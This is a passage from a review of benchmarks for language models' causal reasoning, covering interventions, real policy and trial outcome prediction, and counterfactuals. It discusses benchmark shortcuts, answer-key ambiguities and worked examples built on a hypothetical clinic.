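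The result in the last row of the table is a reason for caution about all the others. Clarke and colleagues gave a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, features such as the length of the question, the presence of certain phrases and a few of the probabilities. It did well because many questions about the effect of an action state the outcome's probability with and without the action, and comparing those two numbers nearly always gives the right answer. In the clinic example, comparing 0.58 with 0.70 in this way gives the wrong answer.

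Clarke and colleagues then deleted information that a proper calculation requires. Removing the background conditions, the causal graph or both lowered the scores of five leading models by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even when the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Tiny changes could also have large effects. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but almost never after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". The researchers conclude that the models have most likely learned the generator's patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data.

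Some of this evidence has other explanations. A model that has to answer yes or no with a number missing can still make a sensible guess. If 90% of treated patients recover and the recovery rate without treatment is unknown, "treatment helps" is more likely to be right than a random answer. The collider questions also count against the idea that models rely on the shortcuts. A collider is a variable with two separate causes, and looking only at cases where it has a particular value can make those causes seem related. Among hospital patients, for example, two unrelated diseases can look linked because either one can put a person in hospital. The collider questions in CLadder are about whether one of the causes affects the other. The answer is always no, so a model that had learned CLadder's patterns should be able to answer from the wording alone. The random forest got every one of these questions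 right, but GPT-5.6 Sol missed nearly a third.

The results therefore show that a high CLadder score is weak evidence that a model can reason about interventions, though they don't show that the models can't. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping a generator and its questions private, or at least comparing models against a simple classifier trained on the public questions.

### Passages, flipped answers and larger systems

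Leaving out the graph and the numbers can make a test harder. *METER* uses 4,145 short passages, each with one multiple-choice question per level. One passage describes a patient with a blocked artery and mentions a procedure that reopens blocked vessels. The intervention question is what to expect if doctors perform the procedure. To limit answers from memory, *METER* includes only pairs of events that three leading models did not classify as causally linked without the passage.

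GPT-5 answered 82.2% of the intervention questions in *METER* correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 81.9%, or 84.7% when the prompt included worked examples. All three scores are well below the human average of 92.8%. Of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers to these questions, 46% were claims that the passage didn't support. Pointing out the relevant sentences improved intervention scores by about 2.5 points, so finding the evidence was only a small part of the difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted *METER*'s answers and people edited and checked them, which leaves more room for dispute than in CLadder, where the answers are calculated.

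*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) pairs questions about the same events that have opposite answers, to penalize matching on familiar words. For example, a monsoon increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams. The answer to "Do more umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon?" is no, while the answer to "Does the monsoon cause both?" is yes. One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that copies the answer from the similar training question will be wrong.

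The only model in the study was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is very small by current standards, so the results are better evidence about training methods than about leading models. The table gives its accuracy by the causal structure of the questions.

| Training | Common cause | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Answers with written reasoning | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
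| Reasoning gradually removed during training | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Training on answers alone barely helped. The model's scores of 52% to 66% suggest a mixture of guessing and partial knowledge, since simply copying the matching answers would have produced scores close to zero. Training on written reasoning helped a great deal, but the reasoning followed fixed formulas that state the causal structure just before the answer. The model may have learned to sort questions into a few types, which is useful but falls short of general causal reasoning. When the researchers put irrelevant text before the reasoning, accuracy fell by an average of 16 points for the model trained on full written reasoning and 9 points for the model whose reasoning they had gradually removed.

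Larger systems also make the questions harder. In *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026), language models write causal simulators, which are structural causal models coded as short Python programs. The simulators grow one variable at a time. For each new variable, a language model proposes the variable and its connections and writes the code, and an automatic check confirms that the program runs and has no causal loops. The tester answers an intervention question by fixing the chosen variable and running the program.

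Small models do much worse when the system has more variables. Qwen2.5-7B answered about 90% of intervention questions correctly when the system had one variable and 5% when it had ten. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which counts an answer as correct only if the value of every variable is correct. A model that got each variable right 90% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

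Averaged over sizes from one to ten variables, GPT-5.5 answered 45.0% of intervention questions correctly in systems with meaningless names and 61.3% in medical ones. Training on simulators raised the score of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 15.5% to 34.9% on the meaningless systems and from 18.6% to 30.8% on the medical ones. GPT-5.5's scores are surprisingly low for a model that writes and debugs software, but they may underestimate what it can do with more time to reason, because Astorga and colleagues did not match the settings across models.

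### Starting from data

An analyst usually gets a table of data and a question, with no list of probabilities. Before calculating anything, the analyst must choose a research design and assumptions that identify the effect. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores identification and estimation separately. It contains 174 questions about 139 real datasets from 73 published political science papers and three textbooks. For each question, a model has to name the design, the treatment, the outcome, the variables to adjust for and the exact quantity to estimate, and then produce the estimate.

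GPT-5.3, with reasoning and a tool for running code, chose the right design for 81.0% of the questions but got the full specification right for only 37.9%. The table omits the single question about a randomized trial, which the model got right.

| Design | How it finds the effect | Right design | Full specification right | Median error in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Compares treated and untreated cases that are alike on measured confounders | 40.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% |
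| Regression discontinuity | Compares cases just above and just below a cutoff | 95.5% | 11.4% | 21.0% |
| Difference-in-differences | Compares changes over time in treated and untreated groups | 94.0% | 59.7% | 9.7% |
| Instrumental variable | Uses something that shifts the treatment and affects the outcome only through it | 86.4% | 36.4% | 50.1% |

The first row shows why separate scores are useful. The model usually named the wrong design, but its estimates were close to the reference answers, so it would have scored well on estimates alone. In the clinic, the same mistake would turn a gain of 15 points into a loss of 12.

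All 24 wrong designs in that row came from one set of questions about home visits for infants, which the model treated as a randomized trial. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the questions misled it. The model may also have recognized the data. The home visits were originally part of a randomized trial, and the version of the data that researchers use for practice leaves out some treated families to make the groups differ.

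The low score for regression discontinuity is partly due to terminology. In 28 of the 44 questions, the model called the quantity a "local average treatment effect", while the answer key had "conditional average treatment effect". Many economists use the model's term for the effect at a cutoff. Accepting it would raise the overall score for full specifications to 54% at most, so many real errors would remain. The most common was leaving out variables that the analysis needed to adjust for, in 42 of the 108 incorrect specifications. The answer key also allows only one design per question, though some datasets support several.

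### Choosing the experiments

A model can also run its own experiments instead of analyzing existing data. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) gave people and models four objects and a machine that some of the objects, called nexioms, could switch on. In one version any single nexiom was enough, while in the other all the nexioms had to be on the machine together. Participants tested whatever combinations they liked, then said which objects were nexioms and which rule applied.

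The "all" rule is harder to discover. If two of the four objects are nexioms, testing each object alone identifies both under the "any" rule. Under the "all" rule, no single object switches the machine on, and only one of the six possible pairs does.

Six models each played 24 games per rule, and 102 of the study's 306 adults played one game each. The table shows how often the models and adults got both the objects and the rule right.

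| Participant | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

GPT-5 succeeded more often than the average adult under both rules. In its successful games under the "all" rule, it used about 10 tests, compared with 11 for the adults. Samiei and colleagues emphasize that even strong models did worse than the top human participants, whom they defined as people who got everything right. No model could therefore have beaten that group on accuracy.

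Adults did better when they ran the tests themselves. Under the "all" rule, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests and 12% of those who proposed tests but saw the results of another person's. The models always ran their own tests, so the study can't show whether doing so helps them in the same way.

### When nobody supplies the graph

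The main objection to tests like CLadder is that they supply information a model would otherwise have to find. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that the questions state both the graph and the data, so they measure how well a model carries out an inference when it has everything it needs. A doctor in a clinic has to work out that severity matters, find out whether the records include it, and consider what else might differ between the groups. A model could apply the adjustment formula very well on these tests and still fail to use it where it is needed. Predicting the effects of real policies is a separate test that requires knowledge no formula supplies.

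Skill with one set of stated graphs may not even carry over to another. Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions designed similarly to CLadder. Every GPT model they tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The random forest scored 79.1%. The GPT models' scores fit their view that success on CLadder doesn't generalize. But it would be strange for GPT-5.6 Sol with extended reasoning to be no better than GPT-3.5, so a fault in the prompts or the answer key is also possible.

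One reply is that the right training does transfer. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* reports that a model trained on its causal questions generalized well to CLadder and three other benchmarks, although Clarke and colleagues note that it didn't check for shortcuts. The simulator study is stronger evidence because its training and test material looked very different. Training Qwen2.5-3B only on code with meaningless names raised its accuracy on intervention questions about medical systems described in prose from 14% to 29%. But the prose stated every rule, so the model never had to discover the causal structure.

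A more direct reply is to hide the causal model and see where the agents go wrong. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) generated a causal model for each problem, had a language model write a story that implied its graph, and produced a dataset to go with it. Twelve AI agents read the stories and analyzed the data with code. All twelve agents recovered the graph almost perfectly, so they did not need a diagram when the stories were clearly written.

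The agents had much more trouble deciding whether the data could answer the question. Their most common reasoning error was to claim they could identify an effect when the graph didn't allow it, usually because they had found an instrumental variable. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and an unmeasured property of the soil influences both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy makes it possible to estimate the effect of irrigation on farms that irrigate because of the subsidy, but estimating the average effect across all farms requires further assumptions. An economist who assumed that the effect is the same on every farm would give an estimate, but that answer would be wrong according to the answer key.

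On an exam modeled on real datasets, GPT-6 Astra made 96% of the yes/no and abstention decisions correctly, and the other eleven agents made between 59% and 81% correctly. Some models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. Leban and colleagues wrote their stories to match the graphs, so every important cause appears in the text, even when it is missing from the data. An agent advising a real clinic might never be told about a cause such as severity.

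## Testing predictions of real policies and experiments

Nobody has the equations for a real labor market, so a tester who asks how a minimum wage affects jobs has to get the answer from a study of what happened when a government introduced or raised one. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups differ only by luck and by the treatment's effects. In a natural experiment, events outside the researchers' control create a similar comparison, for example when one state raises its minimum wage and a neighboring state doesn't. The tester describes the action to a model, hides the result and asks the model to predict it.

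This kind of answer key is less reliable than a computed one because every estimate has a margin of error, and a natural experiment also depends on assumptions, such as that the two states would otherwise have developed alike. The direction of an effect is easy to grade, but decisions usually depend on its size. Predicting that the clinic's treatment helps isn't enough to determine whether the benefit is worth giving up 10 points. Famous studies have well-checked results, but those results may be in a model's training data. New studies avoid that problem, but other researchers have had little time to find their mistakes.

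### Forty policies and five prompts

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) tested four models on 40 well-known policies whose effects peer-reviewed studies had estimated. The policies ranged from class sizes in Tennessee to fines for parents in Israel who collected their children late from daycare. Fourteen questions stated a hypothesis and asked for a yes or no. The other 26 were directional questions, which asked whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy. Each model answered every question ten times with each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials.

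Overall, 79.6% of the answers were correct. The models got 98.7% of the yes/no trials right but only 69.3% of the directional ones.

| Model | Directional questions | Counter-intuitive directional questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6% | 73.5% | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 64.8% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 67.6% |

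The yes/no score provides almost no evidence of causal knowledge, because the correct answer to all 14 questions was "no". A program that always printed "no" would have scored 100%. On the directional questions, "no significant change" was never correct, so someone who guessed between "increase" and "decrease" would have scored about 50%, close to GPT-4.1's result.

The average for directional questions also hides large differences between prompts.

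| Prompt | Directional questions | Counter-intuitive directional questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Reason step by step | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| Fill in a template of mechanisms and confounders | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| Some analysts say the policy had no effect | 34.2% | 41.6% |

When the models wrote out their reasoning, they were right more than 90% of the time. The econometrician prompt made them too cautious, and 65% of their errors with it were wrong predictions of "no significant change". The last prompt was meant to mislead them, and it lowers the average.

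The daycare fine shows how much the wording matters. After the centers introduced the fine, more parents came late, apparently because they felt they were now paying for the extra time instead of breaking an obligation. The question is what would have happened to lateness without the fine, so the correct answer is "decrease", but only 39% of the answers were correct.

The models may have expected a fine to deter people. But a model that knew the finding could also have answered "increase" by describing what the fine did, when the question was about what would have happened without it. "No significant change" is also defensible, since lateness might have stayed the same if nobody had introduced a fine. It would be clearer to ask whether lateness was higher or lower with the fine than it would have been without it.

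### Does intuition explain the errors?

The paper's main claim is that a model's reasoning starts from the same intuition that causes its errors and only partly overcomes it. Compared with asking the question plainly, having the model reason in writing raised accuracy on directional questions by 26.7 points when the finding was obvious and by 13.8 points when it was counter-intuitive.

The raw scores barely support this. Across all prompts, the models got 68.2% of obvious directional questions right, 72.9% of ambiguous ones and 69.0% of counter-intuitive ones. With the plain question, they missed about three in ten of the obvious cases, where intuition should have given them the right answer. Confusion about the negative wording would explain those misses better, and writing out the steps would be a natural way to clear it up.

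The categories are also unreliable. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine predicted the results, and each got 25 or 26 of the 40 right. Their agreement was only 0.32 on kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Thirteen of the 14 yes/no questions were counter-intuitive, so any comparison that includes them mixes the effect of intuitiveness with that of question format. Excluding them leaves eight counter-intuitive questions, all directional. Each is worth 12.5 points of the group's average, and the two gains differ by 12.9 points, so one or two persistently hard questions could account for the difference.

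A ceiling on the scores also complicates the comparison. Both groups started at about 70% with the plain question, and the published averages imply that the obvious cases reached at least 96% with written reasoning. The obvious cases therefore had less room left to improve, so the ceiling can't by itself explain why the others gained less. But it makes the paper's main statistic unstable, because that statistic compares odds. A three-point rise from 96% to 99% increases the odds of a correct answer from 24 to 1 up to 99 to 1.

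He also calls intuitiveness the dominant factor because differences between cases account for 67% of the variation. But the statistical model already controlled for the intuitiveness categories, so the 67% is variation between cases that the categories don't explain. The benchmark does show that some policies are consistently hard. A majority vote over ten runs barely raised the scores, so the models tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

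### Null results and disputed findings

A more balanced test would also include policies that had no detectable effect. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract 10,490 findings from 2,595 economics and finance papers. They gave 19 models a description of the setting, the treatment and the outcome measured, and asked them to choose between a positive effect, a negative effect, no significant effect and a mixed result.

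The best model got about 84% of the economics questions right. But averaged over the benchmark's tasks, accuracy was 77.6% for positive effects, 64.0% for negative effects, 35.2% for mixed results and 19.2% for no significant effect. Most findings in the collection were positive or negative, so a model that rarely predicts a null result can still get a high average. Given the low accuracy on null results here, the models' reliable "no" answers in He's test may have been a response to the format.

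Null results are hard to grade because "no statistically significant effect" can reflect a small sample rather than an ineffective policy. A trial with 200 people can miss an effect that a trial with 20,000 would detect. Testers who want cases where a policy had little or no effect need studies precise enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter.

A result from elsewhere can also mislead a model. In another task, the models saw a related study's finding before predicting the target study's finding. When the two findings differed, the models' average accuracy was 44.3%, about 11.5 points lower than when they saw no related finding. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6%. This is useful to test because a model that advises a government will often see results from a promising trial in another country.

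Experts disagree about the effects of some policies. The hardest question in He's benchmark, with 38% of answers correct, was about US laws that let people carry concealed handguns. In the answer key, these laws increase violent crime, but researchers still debate this, so a model marked wrong may have given an answer that other studies support.

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), by a team including several of the same researchers, identified 1,056 findings from the same collection where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. The commercial models averaged 60.8% on these and 74.5% on the rest. They also did better when the published result matched the pro-intervention expectation (72.5%) than when it matched the pro-market one (64.1%). Of the 20 models tested, 17 leaned this way, while Claude Sonnet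 4.6 and Opus 4.6 leaned slightly the other way.

This gap looks like political bias, and it remained after the researchers matched the questions for difficulty. But it could also arise if the models leaned toward the more common answer when unsure, because 57.7% of the results that fitted one expectation or the other were on the pro-intervention side, as were 59.5% of the models' predictions. A tester could separate the two explanations by using equal numbers of results from each side. Testers should also score disputed findings separately. They can ask what a particular study found, which has a definite answer, but this is closer to testing knowledge of the literature.

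### The size of effects in social science

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In each experiment, different groups read different messages before answering questions. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the answers of many individual respondents in each group, then used the difference between the groups' simulated answers as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data.

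The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), reports that GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the results in a second collection of 15 very large studies, but still about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the effects, predicting them to be around twice their real size, according to a commentary on the study by Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology.

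A correlation can't reveal that problem, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged, but doubling can still reverse a decision. Suppose a drug costs 10 points per patient and produces 6 extra recoveries per 100 patients. At the clinic's values, that benefit is worth 6 points per patient, so the drug isn't worth buying. If a model predicted 12 extra recoveries, the benefit would appear to be worth 12 points and the clinic would buy the drug.

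Simulated people can also seem realistic while the predicted effects are wrong. An effect is the difference between two groups, so an error that raises both groups' answers equally cancels out, but even a small error in one group can hide a small effect. Li and Ji (2026) tested this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging action on climate change. Three small, older models predicted individual answers nearly as well as standard regression methods did, but their errors in predicting the effects were about twice as large.

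The errors were largest for what people did rather than what they believed. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action among real participants, but 0.39 among simulated ones, rising to 0.75 with one style of prompt. The models' answers seem to reflect an assumption that people who are persuaded will act. When the researchers chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, it predicted effects less accurately than the basic prompt in eight of nine comparisons. A team that plans to rely on simulated effects should therefore check them against real effects from similar experiments.

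Asking for the effect directly has given better results with recent models. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the plans researchers had registered before running their studies and used only results that first appeared after each model's training cutoff. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

GPT-6 Astra, tested on the 862 questions from the latest 21 papers, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 52nd percentiles of a typical outcome. Most of the effects were small too, so the error should be compared with that of simple baselines. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Four other models scored between 0.022 and 0.024, while the older GPT-5.1 scored 0.030.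 Some of the remaining error comes from sampling error in the published results. Where Vivalt could estimate that part, it made up nearly two fifths of Astra's mean squared error.

The models also gave a range for each effect that was meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. This is strong evidence that current models can predict the size of unpublished effects in economics, at least for carefully planned studies. The selection of questions may make the models look somewhat better than they are. The registered plans yielded 14,103 questions, but most were dropped because the papers reported no clearly matching result. Models also tended to do better when the plans were longer.

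### Medicine and the natural sciences

Medical trials make good tests because researchers must say in advance what they will measure, but it is hard to be sure that a trial's results are not already public. The platform *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) searches the web for any sign of a trial's results from before a set date and discards the trial if it finds one. People then spent hours checking 50 of the remaining trials by hand and found one doubtful case, in which a blurry photograph of a conference poster had been posted on LinkedIn.

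One type of question is whether a drug will do significantly better than the alternative, such as a placebo. For trials whose results appeared after August 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 74%, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. A small neural network trained on past trials scored 68%. The network also scored 68% at predicting whether a trial would meet its main targets, known as endpoints, but both language models scored only 58%. As with the null results in economics, the answers to these questions depend partly on how many patients the trial enrolled.

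Opus 4.5 had scored 80% on endpoint questions from an earlier set of trials, some of whose results may have been in its training data. The paper uses the drop to 58% to illustrate the danger of testing models on old results they may have trained on. But GPT-5 fell from 78% to 58%, and the paper doesn't suggest that it had seen the earlier results. Most of the drop is therefore probably due to harder questions.

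The description of a trial can also give the result away. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked models whether cancer trials would run to completion, which doesn't directly measure whether the drugs work. When a trial stops early, the official registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who enrolled. The ratio of the two numbers was enough to rank a completed trial above a stopped one 75.5% of the time. With the enrollment figure removed, GPT-5.5 scored 84% on the same measure. It scored 65% on 136 trials whose status became final after its training cutoff. Testers should therefore give a model the record as it stood before the outcome, which is possible here because the registry keeps every old version.

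Laboratory experiments have proved harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. The 15 models tested got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. Accuracy was generally highest on multiple-choice questions and lowest when the model had to supply a number within a range that experts considered acceptable. Background notes written by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but notes that the models wrote for themselves usually made their predictions worse. The models in this study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are older than the best ones in Vivalt's, so the subject matter may not fully explain their worse results.

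### Machine-learning experiments

Experiments on AI systems themselves are cheap to run, so testers can generate new results instead of waiting for somebody to publish them. Models have quickly become better at predicting these results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that leading models of the time, such as o3, did no better than chance at picking which of two research ideas would work better.

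In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. The researchers ran the changes and compared the new scores with the predictions of five models. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the change in score correctly 82% of the time, while the weakest model, Kimi K3, did so 69% of the time. The researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the program worse, so these figures may not apply to a list of ideas that are all meant to help.

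The size of the changes was harder to predict. Opus 5.5's predictions shared about half of their variance with the real changes (R² = 0.49). A real change of 1 unit went with a predicted change of only 0.61 units for Opus 5.5 and less for the other models, so Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. But any sensible forecaster who is unsure will predict changes less extreme than the largest ones that occur.

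Someone deciding which experiment to run needs to know how large the real change will be if the model predicts a change of 1 unit. This second slope equals R² divided by the first slope. It is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8, for Opus 5.5 and between 0.6 and 0.75 for the other four models. By this measure, all five models predicted changes that were somewhat too large. Studies that report a bias in the size of predicted changes should state which of the two slopes they used.

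*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which draws on more than 2,600 experiment records, found that giving models knowledge from past results improved their ranking of new changes in the same setting. With that knowledge, the best gain the models found under a fixed budget of experiments was 15.8% larger.

### What will happen if a policy passes, and what it will cause

A tester who asks "If the city adopts a hiring subsidy, will employment rise?" could want either a forecast of employment or the subsidy's effect on it, and the two can differ even in direction. If cities adopt such subsidies mostly in recessions, adoption is a sign that a city's economy is in trouble. A good forecaster who learns of it will then expect less employment growth, even if the subsidy helps.

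The clinic's numbers also work here if a recession replaces severe illness, the subsidy replaces treatment, and a rise in employment replaces recovery. Recessions and normal years are equally common, and the city adopts the subsidy in 80% of recessions but 20% of normal years. In a recession, the probability that employment rises is 0.5 with the subsidy and 0.3 without it. In a normal year, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8.

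| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| If the city adopts the subsidy, how likely is employment to rise? | 58% |
| If the city doesn't adopt it, how likely is employment to rise? | 70% |
| If a lottery decided whether the city got the subsidy, how much more likely would a rise be with it than without it? | 15 points more likely |

Subtracting the second answer from the first suggests that the subsidy does harm. All three answers are correct, but a tester who wanted the subsidy's effect and asked only the first two questions would mark the model wrong.

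A bill's passage may also mean that it lost its most controversial parts, or that it has strong public support that will make it easier to enforce. *EconCausal* points out that institutions and behavior can develop together, so the outcome a policy is meant to change sometimes helps create the conditions surrounding the policy.

A tester who wants to ask about an effect should name the alternative and say that everything else that was true before the decision stays the same. The tester should also specify the version of the policy, the people, the outcome, the date and the unit. In one question, Vivalt asks for the effect of several versions of an offer "relative to control Group I" on the probability that a visitor buys something, in percentage points. To ask for a forecast instead, the tester should say so, give the date and leave out words such as "effect" and "impact".

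Grading the two kinds of question also requires different evidence. A forecast of what will happen if a policy passes can be graded only if the policy does pass, and then a single observed outcome is enough. Grading a prediction of the policy's effect requires a comparison with similar people or places that didn't get the policy.

Most of the tests above can't show whether a model distinguishes the forecast from the effect. In a randomized trial, knowing that a person got the treatment tells you nothing else about them, so the forecast and the effect agree. Of the 39 papers from which Vivalt drew questions, 37 used some form of randomization. To check whether a model makes the distinction, a tester can describe the city's habits and ask all three questions in the table, then add that the city is in a recession and ask them again. The chance that employment rises with the subsidy is now 50%,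 whether the council or a lottery chose it, because nothing besides the recession affects both the decision and employment in this example.

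## Testing counterfactual reasoning

A severe patient at the clinic went without treatment and did not recover. The family asks whether treatment would have changed that. Half of severe patients recover with treatment, but this patient's chance may have differed from 50%, because the failure to recover is evidence about the patient, who may have been frailer than most. The answer to a counterfactual question should use this kind of evidence, which is not available for the next severe patient because the outcome is not yet known.

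### Three steps

Judea Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question has three steps:

1. Infer the unobserved factors from what happened. Researchers call this step abduction.
2. Change the action and leave the unobserved factors as they were.
3. Recompute the outcome.

The procedure needs equations to work with. Suppose every severe patient has a resilience score that nobody can measure, spread evenly from 0 to 100. Patients recover without treatment if their score is above 70, and with treatment if it is above 50. This reproduces the clinic's recovery rates for severe patients, which are 30% without treatment and 50% with it. For the patient who went untreated and did not recover, the steps are:

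1. The patient's score must be 70 or lower.
2. The patient now gets the treatment and keeps the same score.
3. The patient recovers if the score is between 50 and 70. That covers 20 of the 70 remaining points, so the chance of recovery is 2/7, or about 29%.

If the question omits how ill the patient was, abduction must also include inferring severity. Only 20% of the clinic's untreated patients are severe cases, but severe cases make up 7/15, or about 47%, of the untreated patients who don't recover.

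### Why the clinic's table gives only a range

Other equations fit the same table but give a different answer. Suppose the treatment helps frail patients but interferes with the natural defenses of resilient ones, so that treated patients recover only if their score is 50 or lower. Half of severe patients still recover with treatment, and 30% still recover without it. The untreated patient's score is again 70 or lower, but treatment would now have worked for any score up to 50, so the chance that it would have worked for this patient is 5/7, or about 71%.

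We can find every answer that fits by sorting 100 severe patients into four groups, according to whether they would recover with treatment and whether they would recover without it. Without treatment, 70 would not recover, and the answer is the share of those 70 who would recover with treatment. With treatment, 50 patients recover. Since only 30 recover without it, between 0 and 30 of those 50 would have recovered anyway. The treatment therefore helps between 20 and 50 patients, so the answer lies between 20/70 and 50/70.

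| Severe patients, out of 100 | Treatment never harms | The two outcomes are unrelated | Treatment harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Recover only with treatment | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Recover only without treatment | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Don't recover either way | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| Chance that treatment would have worked for the untreated patient who did not recover | 2/7 | 1/2 | 5/7 |

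The answer is 2/7 only if the treatment never harms anyone. It is 1/2 if a severe patient's outcome without treatment is independent of the same patient's outcome with it. An answer of 1/2 therefore doesn't show whether the model skipped the abduction step or assumed that the two outcomes are independent.

A larger trial wouldn't narrow the range, but information that distinguishes between patients can. For example, a blood test might split severe patients into two equal groups, without doctors using the result to choose whom to treat. In one group, everyone recovers with treatment and 60% recover without it. In the other, nobody recovers either way. The overall rates are unchanged, but the test shows that treatment harms no one, so the answer is exactly 2/7.

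An answer key for a counterfactual question must therefore state its assumptions. A tester whose key lists only 2/7 would mark 5/7 wrong, although the clinic's table allows both. The tester can supply the equations, tell the model that the treatment never harms anyone, or ask for the range. The same problem affects the probability of necessity, which tests of causal attribution use.

### Programs with a hidden number

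Computer programs are a good basis for counterfactual questions because the code contains every equation. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave models short programs with an input x and a hidden number r. The model saw the code, the input and the output, and had to work out what the output would have been with a different input and the same r.

In one of the test programs, r is a whole number from 2 to 8. If x is 15 or less, the program returns r − x. If x is larger, it returns x + r when r is below 5 and x × r otherwise. Suppose the program ran with x = 10 and returned −6. Then r must be 4, and with x = 20 the program would have returned 24. An intervention version of the question states r, so the model only has to run the code.

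Some programs return only the remainder after a division, so several values of r can give the same result. If the program above returned the remainder after dividing by 3, the result for x = 10 would be 0 whether r was 4 or 7. With x = 20, the output would have been 0 in one case and 2 in the other, so both 0 and 2 are correct answers. The key contains every valid answer, and a model gets an exact match only if it lists them all.

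| Exact matches | Simple branches | Longer branches | Three hidden numbers | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 41.7% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 74.4% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap between the two versions of a question is more informative than the scores. For o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy was 25% to 40% lower on the counterfactual version than on the intervention version. Vashishtha and colleagues attribute the gap to the abduction step. Typical failures they found in the models' written reasoning were trying every possible value of r, assuming an arbitrary one, and splitting the problem into unnecessary cases.

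Part of the gap has other causes. With simple branches, o4-mini scored 91.1 on F1, which gives credit for partial lists, so some of its failures were incomplete lists. Working backward from an output is also harder than running a program forward, even for someone who knows how to do it. Trying every value is also a good method when there are only seven.

The study also compared two ways of training small models on programs with simple branches: training them to copy a stronger model's written reasoning, and using reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. Copying raised Qwen2.5-7B's exact matches on similar programs from 13.9% to 59.0%, but its score on while loops ended at 2.1%, slightly below where it started. Reinforcement learning raised the two scores to 67.8% and 8.1%. It also improved performance on word problems with a hidden quantity, such as an undisclosed service fee,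 while copying did not.

### Long chains of invented events

Vashishtha and colleagues complain that many "counterfactual" benchmarks give the model all the information it needs, so it can change the input and calculate forward without inferring anything. They give *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) as an example. It contains 1,200 yes/no questions about chains of five to nine events with nonsense names.

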